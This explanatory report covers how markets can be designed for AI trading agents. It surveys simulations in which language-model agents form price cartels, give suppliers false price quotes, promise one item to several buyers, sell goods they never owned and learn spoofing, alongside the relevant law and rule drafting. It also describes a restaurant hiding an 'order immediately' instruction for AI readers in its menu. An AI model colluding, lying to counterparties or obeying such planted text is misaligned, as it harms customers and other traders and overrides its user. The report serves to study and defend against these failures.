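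Fable 5 would have been harder to stop with a rule. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, in further business simulations, cartels formed in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. Two equally collusive models would show a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which explains only part of the gap, because a larger share of its emails were about coordination. Its scheming was not especially profitable, since it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena.

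The newest results on cartels are better. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

### False quotes to suppliers

Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged these lower prices "for months", though it had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had asked for and failed to get. The competing supplier matched the false price, saving Opus 5.5 35 cents a can.

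Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it deliberately made the figure up. By this standard, GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that the company caught lying to suppliers. Models evidently don't need to lie to score well, even where nobody punishes lying. GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it holds the record for the single-player test with an average of $15,515, compared with $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Opus 5.5.

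A venue could make such claims checkable by requiring suppliers to sign their quotes electronically and buyers to attach any competing offer they cite. Suppliers would then see each other's prices more often, however, and could find it easier to keep them high. These requirements also wouldn't cover a buyer who says it cannot afford more than $1.00. That is ordinary bargaining, and a rule against it would be impractical to enforce.

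### Few games and a known simulation

Four games is a small sample, since a model that colluded in half its games would still avoid a cartel in all four one time in 16. The comparison with Opus 5 is stronger evidence. Opus 5 colluded in all six of its games and Opus 5.5 in none of its four, which would be unlikely if the two models were equally prone to collude. But Opus 5.5 also faced different rivals, neither of which colluded. The thirty refusals suggest that the model itself had changed, although refusals within one game are not independent.

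The models also often identified their setting as a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". This could make a model behave worse than it would with real customers, or better if it treats the situation as a possible test of its honesty. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told TechCrunch that this awareness does little to settle whether the models can be trusted. People trust a player who commits crimes in a video game because they trust the player to know what is real, but he thinks it is less obvious that AI models can tell.

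The Arena therefore shows what these models can do when the rules reward only the final balance and nobody enforces anything. It cannot show how often they would collude or lie on a real venue. The differences between models are more informative than the measured rates, because all the models had the same incentive and some did not act on it.

### An auction with a chat channel

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a larger experiment with a simpler market. Three buyers and three sellers, all language-model agents, traded in an auction with eight rounds of sealed bids. Their instructions were to maximise total profit, and nothing in the prompt suggested coordinating. They could stay silent or send messages through a channel described in the prompt as similar to WhatsApp.

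When the auction matched a bid with an offer to sell, it set the price at the midpoint between them. A seller asking $70 who was matched with a buyer bidding $93 received $81.50. Each extra dollar on the asking price therefore raised the seller's revenue by 50 cents, as long as no cheaper seller took the match. Sellers could remove the risk of being undercut by agreeing on a minimum price, and agents built on every model in the experiment tried to do so. Some also proposed taking turns, with one seller asking $79 while another asked at least $80, then swapping roles in the next round.

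OpenAI's o3 model scored each agent's conduct from 0 to 10 for illegality, based on the logs. The table gives the share of games in which each model scored at least 7.

| Developer | Models, with share of games |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen-3 235B (57%) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (36%), Claude Sonnet 4 (32%) |
| DeepSeek | R1 (71%), V3 (26%) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (39%) |
| Mistral | Medium 3 (47%) |
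| OpenAI | o4-mini (62%), o3 (51%), GPT-4o (23%) |
| xAI | Grok 4 (75%), Grok 3 Mini Beta (30%), Grok 3 Beta (19%) |

The table covers models from 2025, and the model that judged them was also one of the contestants. A bigger weakness is that it scored what agents wrote, so an agent could get a high score even if its rivals ignored its proposals. The table is therefore better evidence of how often models try to form a cartel than of how much more buyers paid as a result.

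In a variation on the experiment with messages between sellers switched off, some agents colluded with buyers instead. In one game, Claude Opus 4 asked $40, its partner bid $64, and they traded at the midpoint, $52. They repeated this arrangement six times. The low asking price put the seller ahead of other sellers and the high bid put the buyer ahead of other buyers, but neither had to trade at the price it had named. The problem lies as much in the midpoint rule as in the messages. If everyone in a round traded at one common price, a pair could not set a private price for itself.

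### Buyers' agents in Magentic Marketplace

A seller's agent can also deceive an ordinary customer's agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mostly at Microsoft, for studying this. Customers' agents search for a business such as a Mexican restaurant, ask questions, receive order proposals and pay. The strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search worked ideally, and results got much worse as the market grew.

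Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying quickly gave 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. A bias this strong leads restaurants to compete on how quickly they answer instead of how well they cook.

Collecting proposals until a deadline and showing them together in random order would end the race, for the same reason that batch auctions do, but it would not remove the bias toward the first offer. Suppose three restaurants make offers that would leave the customer $10, $7 and $4 better off. An agent that takes the first offer in a random list gains $7 on average, $3 less than if it compared them and chose the best. The venue could also require an agent to rate every offer against the customer's request before it can pay.

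Bansal and colleagues also examined manipulation and found weaknesses across models. A restaurant's agent might claim an award it never won, or hide an instruction in its menu, such as one telling any AI reader to order immediately. A customer's language model receives the menu and the customer's wishes as one stream of text, so it may follow the restaurant's instruction instead of the customer's.

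The two tricks call for different defences. A venue can check an award and display it in a field that sellers cannot edit. Because it cannot check every sentence for hidden commands, it can use one program to read the conversation and another to authorise payments. The second program would see only fixed fields such as the price, the items and the delivery time. A hidden command in a menu could still affect which restaurant is chosen, because the program that reads the menu makes that choice, but it could not raise the payment above the customer's limit.

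### Promising the same phone twice

In a market for second-hand goods, agents also make promises about things the venue never sees. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated three such markets, each with 100 agents that bought and sold for 30 days. For each test, they copied a market, put a model in control of 20 of the agents and ran the copy for another week. They tested five models in all three markets under three conditions: ordinary instructions, sales targets and deadlines, and orders to exploit other traders. This made 45 runs in total.

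The simulator keeps a record of who owns each item and in what condition, so Wang and colleagues could compare what agents claimed with the truth. They looked for six failures:

- overstating an item's condition;
- listing an item the seller does not have;
- promising one item to several buyers;
- confirming a deal before delivery or inspection;
- giving out personal details or moving payment off the platform;
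- claiming a reputation that the records do not support.

Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Targets and deadlines raised agreed deals from 1,457 to 1,921, and every model made more double promises. In 15.4% of the tested sellers' deals under ordinary instructions, both sides confirmed the deal even though the item was missing or worse than described. When agents were ordered to exploit others, the share was 33.4%, and 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from selling things the agents had never owned.

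The market's rules made some of this easy. As on many real sites, accepting an offer did not reserve the item, so a seller could accept $200 for a phone and then $210 for the same phone. A venue that holds the stock or keeps a reliable record of it can prevent this by never letting accepted offers for an item exceed the units in stock. The buyer's inspection was also weak. It returned the condition stored with the listing, so a buyer who checked a phone listed as "like new" saw the seller's own claim again.

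Deposits deter some of these failures better than others. A seller who drops the $200 buyer for the $210 one gains $10, so a $15 deposit is enough to deter it. A seller who never had a phone gains the whole $200, which is more than any ordinary deposit. In that case, the venue would do better to hold the buyer's payment until the phone arrives. It should also rely on the carrier's delivery record, since agents in BazaarBench confirmed deals before anything had been delivered.

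### Contracts, mediation and sanctions

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares several ways of making agents keep promises. Its market has 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3 and told to care only about their own total utility. Each agent produces one of three goods. It loses 1 unit of utility for each item it produces and gains 3 for each item of the other goods it consumes, so a one-for-one swap leaves each side 2 better off. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or defect, which means taking the goods and sending nothing back.

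Agents could always send private and public messages. Ng and Shen added one mechanism at a time for 200 rounds and, from round 51, introduced saboteurs that always defected. The figures are the average honest agent's utility.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | Rounds 151–200, 16 saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and add trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
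| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Under mediation, either agent can hand a trade to a neutral program. If both do, the program moves both sets of goods and neither agent can defect. The agents vote at the start on what the program should do when only one of them delegates. They used mediation for 57.8% of trades.

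Contracts, by contrast, work by punishment. Two agents sign terms of delivery, and one that fails to deliver pays the other 6 units, which wipes out the gain from three successful swaps. Self-interested agents treated the penalty as a risk. Of 4,817 contracts, agents rejected 723 and let another 725 expire. Of the 3,330 that came due, 708 ended in a breach. Agents that had paid a penalty became even less willing to sign. Honest agents had to propose, review and sign contracts for swaps they would have completed anyway. The contract market had 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market with messages alone.

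That comparison makes contracts look worse than they were. Agents made 78% fewer trades but ended up only 7% worse off, so the average trade must have been worth much more. Contracts also remained effective as saboteurs arrived, and in the last 50 rounds they did slightly better than messages alone. CoopEval (Tewolde et al.), an earlier benchmark in which language models played simple games with no goods to deliver, found contracts and mediation to be the most effective mechanisms. In the marketplace, the main problems with contracts seem to have been the paperwork and the risk of accidental breach, which a venue could reduce with standard terms and a smaller penalty.

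Costly sanctions let an agent spend 1 unit to destroy 3 of another's. Ng and Shen attribute the poor performance of the market with sanctions to free-riding, since every agent would like someone else to pay for the punishment. Free-riding cannot be the whole explanation, because if nobody had used the sanctions, this market should have done about as well as the one with messages alone. Instead, it was far behind in the first 50 rounds, before there were any saboteurs to punish. Perhaps honest agents punished each other, which destroys 4 units each time. The market with an adjudicator also fell behind early.

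Ng and Shen ran each mechanism only once, so small differences in the table mean little. Their attempts to break mediation show how large the random variation may be. They replaced the fixed saboteurs with language-model agents and improved the agents' instructions over six versions. The first version was meant to do damage, but honest agents' utility rose by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that the inept saboteurs gave others more chances to trade, though the rise could also be due to luck. The gap between mediation and sanctions is large enough to take seriously, but the order in the middle of the table could easily change in another run.

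The most effective attack cut honest agents' utility by 13.3%, to 1,350. Saboteurs sent private messages that cited a real trade and added a motive nobody could check, such as a partner saving its best deals for someone else. They also sent hundreds of attractive proposals they never meant to honour. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. Although mediation could make each trade safe, it could not make agents trust each other enough to propose one.

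The mediator was also free and could see exactly what each side had delivered, which may not be true of a real one. If one partner in ten would defect and the mediator cancels those trades, it saves an agent an item that cost 1 unit to make in one trade out of ten, so its service is worth at most 0.1 units per trade. A mediator for used phones would also need someone to inspect each phone.

### Comparing the remedies

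| Remedy | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No channel | Switching off messages between sellers led some to collude with buyers | Agents can keep prices high without messages, and buyers cannot ask questions |
| Public channel only | Ng and Shen's strongest attack relied on private messages | Sellers can propose a price floor in public too |
| Logged messages | Logs exposed false quotes and broken truces in the Arena | Useless if nobody acts on them |
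| Deposits | No direct test in these experiments | Too small to deter the sale of goods that do not exist |
| Binding contracts | Slightly worse than messages alone, but steady under attack | Slow, and agents fear the penalty |
| Mediation | Best of eight conditions | Someone has to verify the goods |
| Costly sanctions | Worst of eight conditions | Punishment destroys value and may hit honest agents |

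Closing the message channel makes sense when agents trade identical goods and have nothing to ask each other, as in an order book. The venue would still have to watch for other channels, since OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Agents could also signal through their orders, just as the Southampton programs recognised each other by their opening moves.

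Where agents need to talk, a log of their messages is much more useful if the venue compares it with its own records. Opus 5 once waited a week before telling Kimi that it had broken a pricing promise. A program that compared the emails with the price list could have found both the illegal agreement and the breach on the first day. It would miss agreements in coded language and raise false alarms about innocent remarks on prices, so a person would have to review its findings before anyone paid a fine.

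Any tool that makes promises binding also needs a limit on what agents can promise. Ng and Shen's contracts covered only deliveries. If sellers could write a minimum price into a contract with a penalty of 6 units, the venue would be giving a cartel's members a reason not to undercut each other by a cent, which the agents in the Arena lacked. A standard form with fields only for the goods, quantity, price between the two parties and delivery date leaves no room for such a clause.

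## Writing conduct rules when no person intended the manipulation

An agent that cannot send messages can still mislead other traders through its orders. Each order in the book is a sign that somebody wants to buy or sell, but a trader can post an order without wanting it filled. American law mostly forbids this based on the trader's intent, which works badly when a learning agent has found the tactic by itself and its operator has never heard of it.

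### How spoofing works

A spoofer posts an order that it means to cancel. Suppose the best bid on the apple exchange is £20.10 a crate and the best offer is £22. A program with ten crates to sell could get £20.10 for them at once. Instead it does the following:

1. It posts a bid for 200 crates at £20. Sellers trade with the better bid at £20.10 first, so the program is unlikely to have to buy anything.
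2. Other buyers see the long queue and conclude that £20 is no longer enough. One of them bids £21 for ten crates.
3. The program sells its ten crates at £21 and cancels the bid for 200.

The program has made an extra £9. It risked a large seller arriving before the cancellation and leaving it with 200 unwanted crates, but cancelling quickly keeps this risk small. One alleged case, from a 2013 notice by Britain's FCA, lasted 0.6 seconds.

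### A simulated market with a spoofer

Spoofing works only on traders who read the order book. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) tested whether traders would still read it if they knew a spoofer was present. Their simulated market has 28 or 65 ordinary traders, who each receive an imprecise estimate of what the asset is worth and buy or sell one unit at a time.

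The ordinary traders can follow two kinds of strategy. "Zero intelligence" traders ignore other people's orders and bid their own valuation minus a random margin. "Heuristic belief learning" traders also use recent orders to estimate the chance that a bid at price *P* will succeed:

$$f(P) = \frac{A(P)}{A(P) + R(P)}$$

*A* is the number of recent bids at or below *P* that traded, plus the number of recent offers to sell at or below *P*. *R* is the number of recent bids at or above *P* that failed to trade. A buyer who values the asset at *v* chooses the price that maximises (*v* − *P*) × *f*(*P*).

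For example, a buyer values a crate at £24 and is choosing between bids of £20 and £21. If *A* is 6 and *R* is 2 at £20, that bid has a 75% chance of being accepted and an expected gain of £3.00. If a bid of £21 has a 90% chance, its expected gain is £2.70, so the buyer bids £20. The spoofer's bids for 200 crates then sit unfilled at £20, and the buyer eventually counts each crate as a failed bid. The estimated chance at £20 drops to 6 in 208, or about 3%, and the expected gain drops to 12p. The estimate for £21 has not changed, so the buyer bids £21.

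Wang and colleagues ran each market with and without the spoofer, keeping everything else the same. The spoofer raised prices in every market that included traders who read the order book. The effect was larger with 28 traders than with 65, and it tended to fade as traders gathered better information of their own.

| | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible gains from trade | 18,389 | 43,526 |
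| Change for all book readers together | −184 | −238 |
| Change for all traders who ignore the book | +19 | +40 |
| Net change | −165 | −198 |

The net loss is less than 1% of the possible gains. No one gained this amount, because the spoofer in this comparison never traded. In a separate test, a spoofer bought one unit, pushed up the price and sold the unit. With 28 traders, it made 206.1, compared with 201.8 without spoofing. A larger position would presumably have earned more.

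Next, the researchers let the traders change strategy in response to the spoofer. Fewer read the order book, but some still did in most of the markets, and total gains remained higher in markets where some traders read it than in markets where none did. The book still contained many genuine orders, so ignoring it cost traders more than occasionally being fooled. Traders are therefore unlikely to end spoofing by protecting themselves. But the simulation may overstate the danger, since its spoofer reacts instantly and never has to buy what it bids for.

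Wang and colleagues propose hiding the best few price levels in the order book from everyone. A spoofer must then place its bid further from the best price for others to see it, and it cannot easily tell how many genuine orders are ahead of it. Hiding prices also makes the book less useful to honest traders who read it, and the benefit depends on market conditions.

### Agents that learn to manipulate

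An agent can learn the same behaviour when it is rewarded only for profit. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) had a program search for profitable trades in an artificial market. Its builder did not intend any manipulation, but according to Tsaknaki and colleagues, the program discovered a "pump and dump" strategy, buying to attract trend followers and then selling to them.

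Mizuta points out that an agent can learn manipulation only if its training shows how its own orders move prices. When an agent trains on recorded prices, its orders do not change them, so manipulation is never profitable. Investigators can therefore ask operators how the agent was trained. An agent trained only on recordings probably did not learn manipulation in training, but it could learn it later if it continues to adapt in the live market.

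### What American and European law require

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the 2010 ban on spoofing in American futures markets, said in 2013 that trading counts as spoofing only if the trader intends to cancel the order, and that recklessness is not enough. For shares, the main anti-fraud provision, Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, requires an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, though many courts accept extreme recklessness as sufficient.

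Prosecutors can look for intent in the design of a scripted algorithm. In 2015 a jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing after his programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act as a decoy. With a learning agent, there may be no programmer who received such a request. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) identifies this as a central difficulty for regulators. In Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law*, Joe Hall, a partner at the firm, argues that American manipulation law assumes that somebody wants to deceive other traders, and that AI agents undermine this assumption.

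American regulators can punish some conduct without proving intent to deceive. The 2010 statute also forbids reckless disregard for orderly trading at the close of a futures market, and regulators can fine registered firms for failing to supervise their trading. That supervision duty does not cover a private customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded the firms they oversee that existing duties apply whether or not they use AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission withdrew a proposed rule on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive software in June 2025.

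EU law relies less on intent. Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation covers any order or other behaviour that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, or that secures an artificial price. Traders have a defence if they can show that they had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. Regulators can therefore fine a firm for spoofing that its agent learned, without proving that anyone meant to mislead. A separate directive requires member states to treat manipulation as a crime, but only in serious cases where someone commits it intentionally.

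The EU also regulates how investment firms build and run algorithms. MiFID II, its main law on investment services, requires effective controls, and a technical standard called RTS 6 adds rules on testing, monitoring and records. According to *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, trading algorithms should not behave in an unintended manner under Article 5(4) of RTS 6. Taken literally, this would forbid not only manipulation but also harmless discoveries, such as the apple trader's use of a traffic camera if its agent had found the camera by itself.

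### Whether the law has to change

Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman argue that manipulation law may fail against agents like the one in their benchmark experiment. If a law requires intent, and an ordinary profit reward is enough to produce manipulation, then nobody has broken the law, because the operator can truthfully say that they asked only for profit and the program has no state of mind that a court would recognise.

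The argument is strongest for the first offence. Once a venue has sent an operator a record of the false bids, the operator can no longer plead ignorance if it leaves the agent running. Prompt warnings therefore help close the gap, though they do not compensate anyone for the earlier losses. Operators can also get around them by replacing the agent with a newly trained one that finds a slightly different trick.

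Alessio Azzutti, a legal scholar at the University of Glasgow, thinks European law has serious gaps too. His *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (2024) criticises uncertain prohibitions and penalties that differ between member states. Supervisors depend on venues for much of their information, and nobody watches all the markets together, so a manipulator who trades on one venue and profits on another could escape notice.

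His remedies include a definition of manipulation centred on harm, several layers of liability and shared surveillance technology. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* adds "bounty hunters", private parties who would help enforce the rules, and more central powers for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl call existing safeguards obsolete in an earlier chapter, *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*.

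Filippo Annunziata, a professor of financial markets law at Bocconi University, disagrees. He told Butler, in *Trading bots are evolving*, that the Market Abuse Regulation and MiFID II "shouldn't be revised". He would rather give supervisors better tools for finding manipulation and ask developers to build in circuit breakers that stop an agent before it risks manipulating the market. ESMA told Butler that manipulation by AI bots was a realistic concern but that it had no specific information or statistics on actual cases.

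Annunziata has the better argument on fines, because Article 12 already covers misleading signals that nobody intended. Azzutti has the stronger case on criminal penalties and on manipulation that spans several markets or countries. Both want supervisors to have better technology, which would help under either version of the law. Neither can point to a known case in which an agent spoofed a European market by itself and the regulator lost because it had no suitable rule.

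### Four ways to draft the rule

A venue has more freedom than a court, because participants accept its rulebook when they join. Suppose a learning agent on the apple exchange repeats the spoof described above fifty times a day without its operator's knowledge. A good rule should stop the agent without punishing an honest dealer, who sometimes leaves a similar record. For example, the dealer might bid for 200 crates, sell ten to a customer, then cancel the bid after seeing that the harvest is larger than expected.

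The exchange could write a list of banned acts. For example, it could forbid anyone to cancel a bid for more than 100 crates within ten seconds of selling. Software can enforce this rule immediately, and an operator can train an agent to follow it. But the agent can also learn to get around the rule by bidding for exactly 100 crates or waiting eleven seconds. The rule would also force honest dealers to leave out-of-date bids in the book for ten seconds. Faster traders could sell to them at those outdated prices, causing the dealers losses, so dealers would bid for fewer crates or at lower prices.

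Quick cancellation is also too common to prove spoofing. Wang and colleagues cite a study that found traders cancelled 95% of limit orders on the American exchange Nasdaq, with a median lifetime of under a second. Some economists want to charge a fee for each cancellation, but critics say this would discourage the dealers other people rely on.

A list also misses manipulation that happens outside the order book. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) describes a simulated learning agent that trades and uses a language model to write social media posts. Such an agent could move the price without posting a false order. In a real case described by AFM, an account with about 1,100 followers falsely claimed in April 2025 that President Trump was considering a pause in tariffs, and the S&P 500 swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4% within minutes.

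The exchange could instead adopt a broad standard that forbids any conduct that gives a misleading impression of supply or demand, as Article 12 roughly does. This covers the bid for 100 crates, the eleven-second wait and the false post. But nobody can be sure in advance what it covers. The dealer may have to explain its cancellation to a panel months later, and a cautious dealer will avoid large bids. The learning agent cannot read the standard, and a panel's decision comes too late to affect its training.

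Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar at Harvard, set out the classic economic comparison of rules and standards in 1992. A detailed rule costs more to write than a standard but less to apply, so it suits conduct that occurs often. Suppose a rule costs £100,000 to write and £500 per case, while a standard costs £10,000 to write and £5,000 per case. The rule becomes cheaper after 20 cases. Trading agents can produce thousands of cases, which favours the rule. But they also find ways round it, and if they do so after ten cases, the exchange will have spent £105,000 on the rule, compared with £60,000 for the standard.

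Under a **test of effects**, the exchange checks whether the orders distorted the price, regardless of anyone's intent. Wang and colleagues could measure this directly because they ran every market twice. A real exchange sees only what happened, so it has to estimate what the price would have been without those orders.

Repetition makes the estimate much easier. If the agent spoofs fifty times a day, it leaves 1,000 examples in 20 trading days. If the price rises by an average of 80p before the agent's sales and falls back by 75p after its cancellations, the pattern is unlikely to be chance. The dealer's cancellations should show no such pattern, because the dealer cancels when news has changed what apples are worth, and the price then stays at its new level.

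The test could still deter large investors. A pension fund that buys 500 crates also pushes up the price, and part of the rise fades once the fund stops buying. The exchange can protect the fund by finding a violation only if the trader also sold into the rise. That condition would miss a manipulator who profits elsewhere, as the agent in Barr's experiment did through its outside holdings. A test of effects also misses failed attempts and tricks that an agent uses only a few times.

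**Strict liability for the operator.** The operator is liable for a breach even if it was careful and meant no harm. The exchange still has to define a breach, so strict liability has to be combined with one of the other rules. If only intent counts, an operator that suspects its agent is spoofing has a reason not to investigate, and strict liability removes that reason.

Suppose an untested agent would cause £50,000 of harm a year, and £20,000 of testing would prevent 90% of it. If the exchange detects every breach and fines the operator the amount of the harm, the operator expects to pay £50,000 without testing and £25,000 with it, including the cost of the tests, so it tests the agent. If the exchange detects only a quarter of the breaches, the operator expects to pay £12,500 without testing and £21,250 with it, so it skips the tests. The fine then has to be four times the harm to give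 the same incentive.

Strict liability fails when the exchange cannot find the operator or the operator cannot pay. It also discourages hobbyists and small firms that rent a model they cannot inspect. One response is a defence for operators who took proper precautions. *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation* explores such a "compliance by design" defence for insider trading by autonomous systems. It would protect careful firms, but it could also shield firms that are merely good at producing documents.

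| Rule | What it misses | Honest trading it deters |
|---|---|---|
| List of banned acts | Small variations, and tricks outside the order book | Quick cancellation after news |
| Broad standard | Agents that finish training before a panel decides | Large or unusual orders |
| Test of effects | Failed attempts, rare tricks and profits made elsewhere | Large purchases that move the price |
| Strict liability for the operator | Operators who are anonymous or cannot pay | Hobbyists and firms that rent their models |

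The exchange can combine the two approaches. Its software could reject a short list of harmful order sequences, which matters especially for language-model agents that treat accepted orders as permitted. A broad standard, supported by evidence of effects, could cover variations on those sequences. The agent's operator would give up the profits from any breach regardless of fault, while further fines would depend on carelessness or intent. A dealer would not lose its place on the exchange for an accidental breach.

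### State laws on pricing algorithms

American states have faced a similar drafting problem with algorithms that set rents and the prices of ordinary goods. Antitrust law normally requires an agreement between competitors, just as much of manipulation law requires intent. Sellers whose programs separately learn to keep prices high may have neither agreed to do so nor intended it.

California's law, in force since January 2026, covers "common pricing algorithms", tools that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. It forbids using or distributing such a tool as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it forbids coercing anyone to adopt the price the tool recommends. It also makes it easier to bring a case to court. The law does not cover sellers whose programs learn independently. If two sellers rent the same language model, the model might count as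 a common pricing algorithm, but a claimant would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

New York's law is narrower and less demanding about state of mind. Since December 2025 it has prohibited landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that combines information from several owners. It covers landlords who act knowingly or with reckless disregard, so a landlord cannot avoid liability by deliberately not asking how the software works. This approach is easy to apply to a known product in one industry, but it would be much less useful against a new trading strategy that has no name or vendor.

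### What the Dutch and British authorities asked for in 2026

In a study published in April, AFM uses learned spoofing as its example of manipulation without bad intent, and insists that firms remain responsible for their systems however complex they become. FMSB (2026), an industry body that writes standards for wholesale markets, agrees and wants the coders, traders and managers behind a machine's decisions to be clearly accountable. It considers many of the risks already well managed, but accepts that new uses of AI could outpace particular safeguards.

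The Dutch regulator's most practical request is for every agent that can submit, change or cancel orders to have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that is accountable for it. Any agents that agent creates would inherit its regulatory status. This would prevent an operator from avoiding a penalty by blaming a sub-agent, provided the venue verifies the sponsor.

AFM also wants firms to show that their safeguards still work after an agent has gone live and after each retraining, because later training can weaken them. Firms would keep a record of versions, retraining, changes to the agent's objective and human interventions. These records would help investigators assess the operator's state of mind, which is hard to prove under intent-based law. If an agent began to spoof the day after its operator removed a penalty for cancelled orders, an investigator would have good evidence of at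 least carelessness.

For manipulation outside the order book, the AFM suggests reading Article 12's phrase "any other behaviour" to include poisoned data, meaning false information planted where trading models will find it. This would need a new interpretation rather than a new law, which fits Annunziata's position. The AFM presents all of these as proposals for debate.

In April, Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank was already using simulations to study whether agents might sell together in a crisis. On 30 June, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a human to check every action was unlikely to be realistic. Seers, in *Bank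 of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, describes her remarks as a potential shift after years in which the authorities had called existing frameworks sufficient.

Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, did not propose a specific rule. She said that more sophisticated arrangements for accountability may be needed, and raised the possibility of market-wide limits or kill switches for faulty models. She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims. For a learning agent, this could mean replacing a pure profit reward with

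$$R = \text{profit} - \lambda H$$

where *H* is the harm to the market and λ is the weight the agent must give it. If the £9 spoof costs other traders £10 and λ is 1, the agent receives −£1 and learns to avoid it. Unlike a fine that arrives years later, this penalty reaches the agent while it is still learning. But somebody has to measure *H* during training, which is as difficult as applying a test of effects, and the agent may learn to cause harm that the measure leaves out. AFM warns that harmful behaviour can persist even when the objective includes such constraints.

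## Covering edge cases: defaults, errors, impossible prices and halts

Conduct rules deal with traders who mislead others, but a market also needs rules for when a bidder cannot pay, a program breaks or a price turns negative. Designers can look for such edge cases by listing every quantity in the rules and asking the same eight questions about each. The table does this for the apple exchange.

| Question | What could happen | A rule that covers it |
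|---|---|---|
| What if it is zero? | The price falls to £0, so a limit of 10% either way allows no movement | Give every percentage limit a minimum in pounds |
| Below zero? | The apples rot, and sellers would pay to have them taken away | Accept negative prices in every system, or close the market at zero and state what holders receive |
| A tie? | Two bids have the same price and the same arrival time | Draw lots |
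| Missing? | Nobody trades on Friday, so the contract has no settlement price | Settle on the next day with at least ten trades |
| Late? | An order sent at 11:59:59 arrives after noon | The exchange's clock decides |
| Duplicated? | A program gets no confirmation, sends its order again and buys twice | Number every order and ignore repeats |
| What if a participant vanishes? | A connection fails while the agent has bids in the book | Cancel its orders after five seconds of silence |
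| Or cannot pay? | A buyer owes £200 and has £50 | Take a deposit in advance, and state who bears the rest |

Six quantities and eight questions make 48 cases, which two people can work through in an afternoon. Each answer adds new quantities, such as the five seconds and the ten trades, which need the same questions. Pairs of cases are harder because there are 1,128 of them, too many to discuss in a meeting. It also helps to ask who would profit from causing each case and what it would cost them, because agents will look for cases that are cheap to cause.

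### Bidders who could walk away

In 1993 the Australian government auctioned two satellite pay-television licences by sealed bid. It charged A$500 per application and took no deposit. The Independent reported that bids were generally expected to be between A$60 million and A$90 million. Two companies that Milliken (1993) calls obscure, Hi Vision and Ucom, won with A$212 million and A$177 million. Neither could raise the money by the deadline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite TV Bid Thrown Out* (1993).

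The licences then went to lower bids. *CHAPTER THREE* (1999), an account of the licensing process, explains that applicants had each filed several progressively lower bids, hoping one would be low enough to attract funding. McAfee's *Auction Design for the Real World* puts the final prices at A$117 million and A$77 million, so the withdrawals halved the government's revenue.

Suppose a bidder files 20 bids, from A$212 million down to A$117 million in steps of A$5 million, and pays A$10,000 in total fees. If the best rival has bid A$115 million, the bidder can default on its 19 higher bids in turn and pay A$117 million. Its top bid makes it almost certain to win, yet it pays little more than the rival offered. Each default also gives it more time to find a lender.

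The government afterwards required a 5% deposit. On a bid of A$212 million this is A$10.6 million, which is more than the A$5 million saved by dropping to the next bid. But a bidder that files only the highest and lowest of the 20 bids would forfeit A$10.6 million to save A$95 million. The missing rule is:

> A winner that does not pay by the deadline loses its deposit and all its other bids, and owes the difference if the licence then sells for less.

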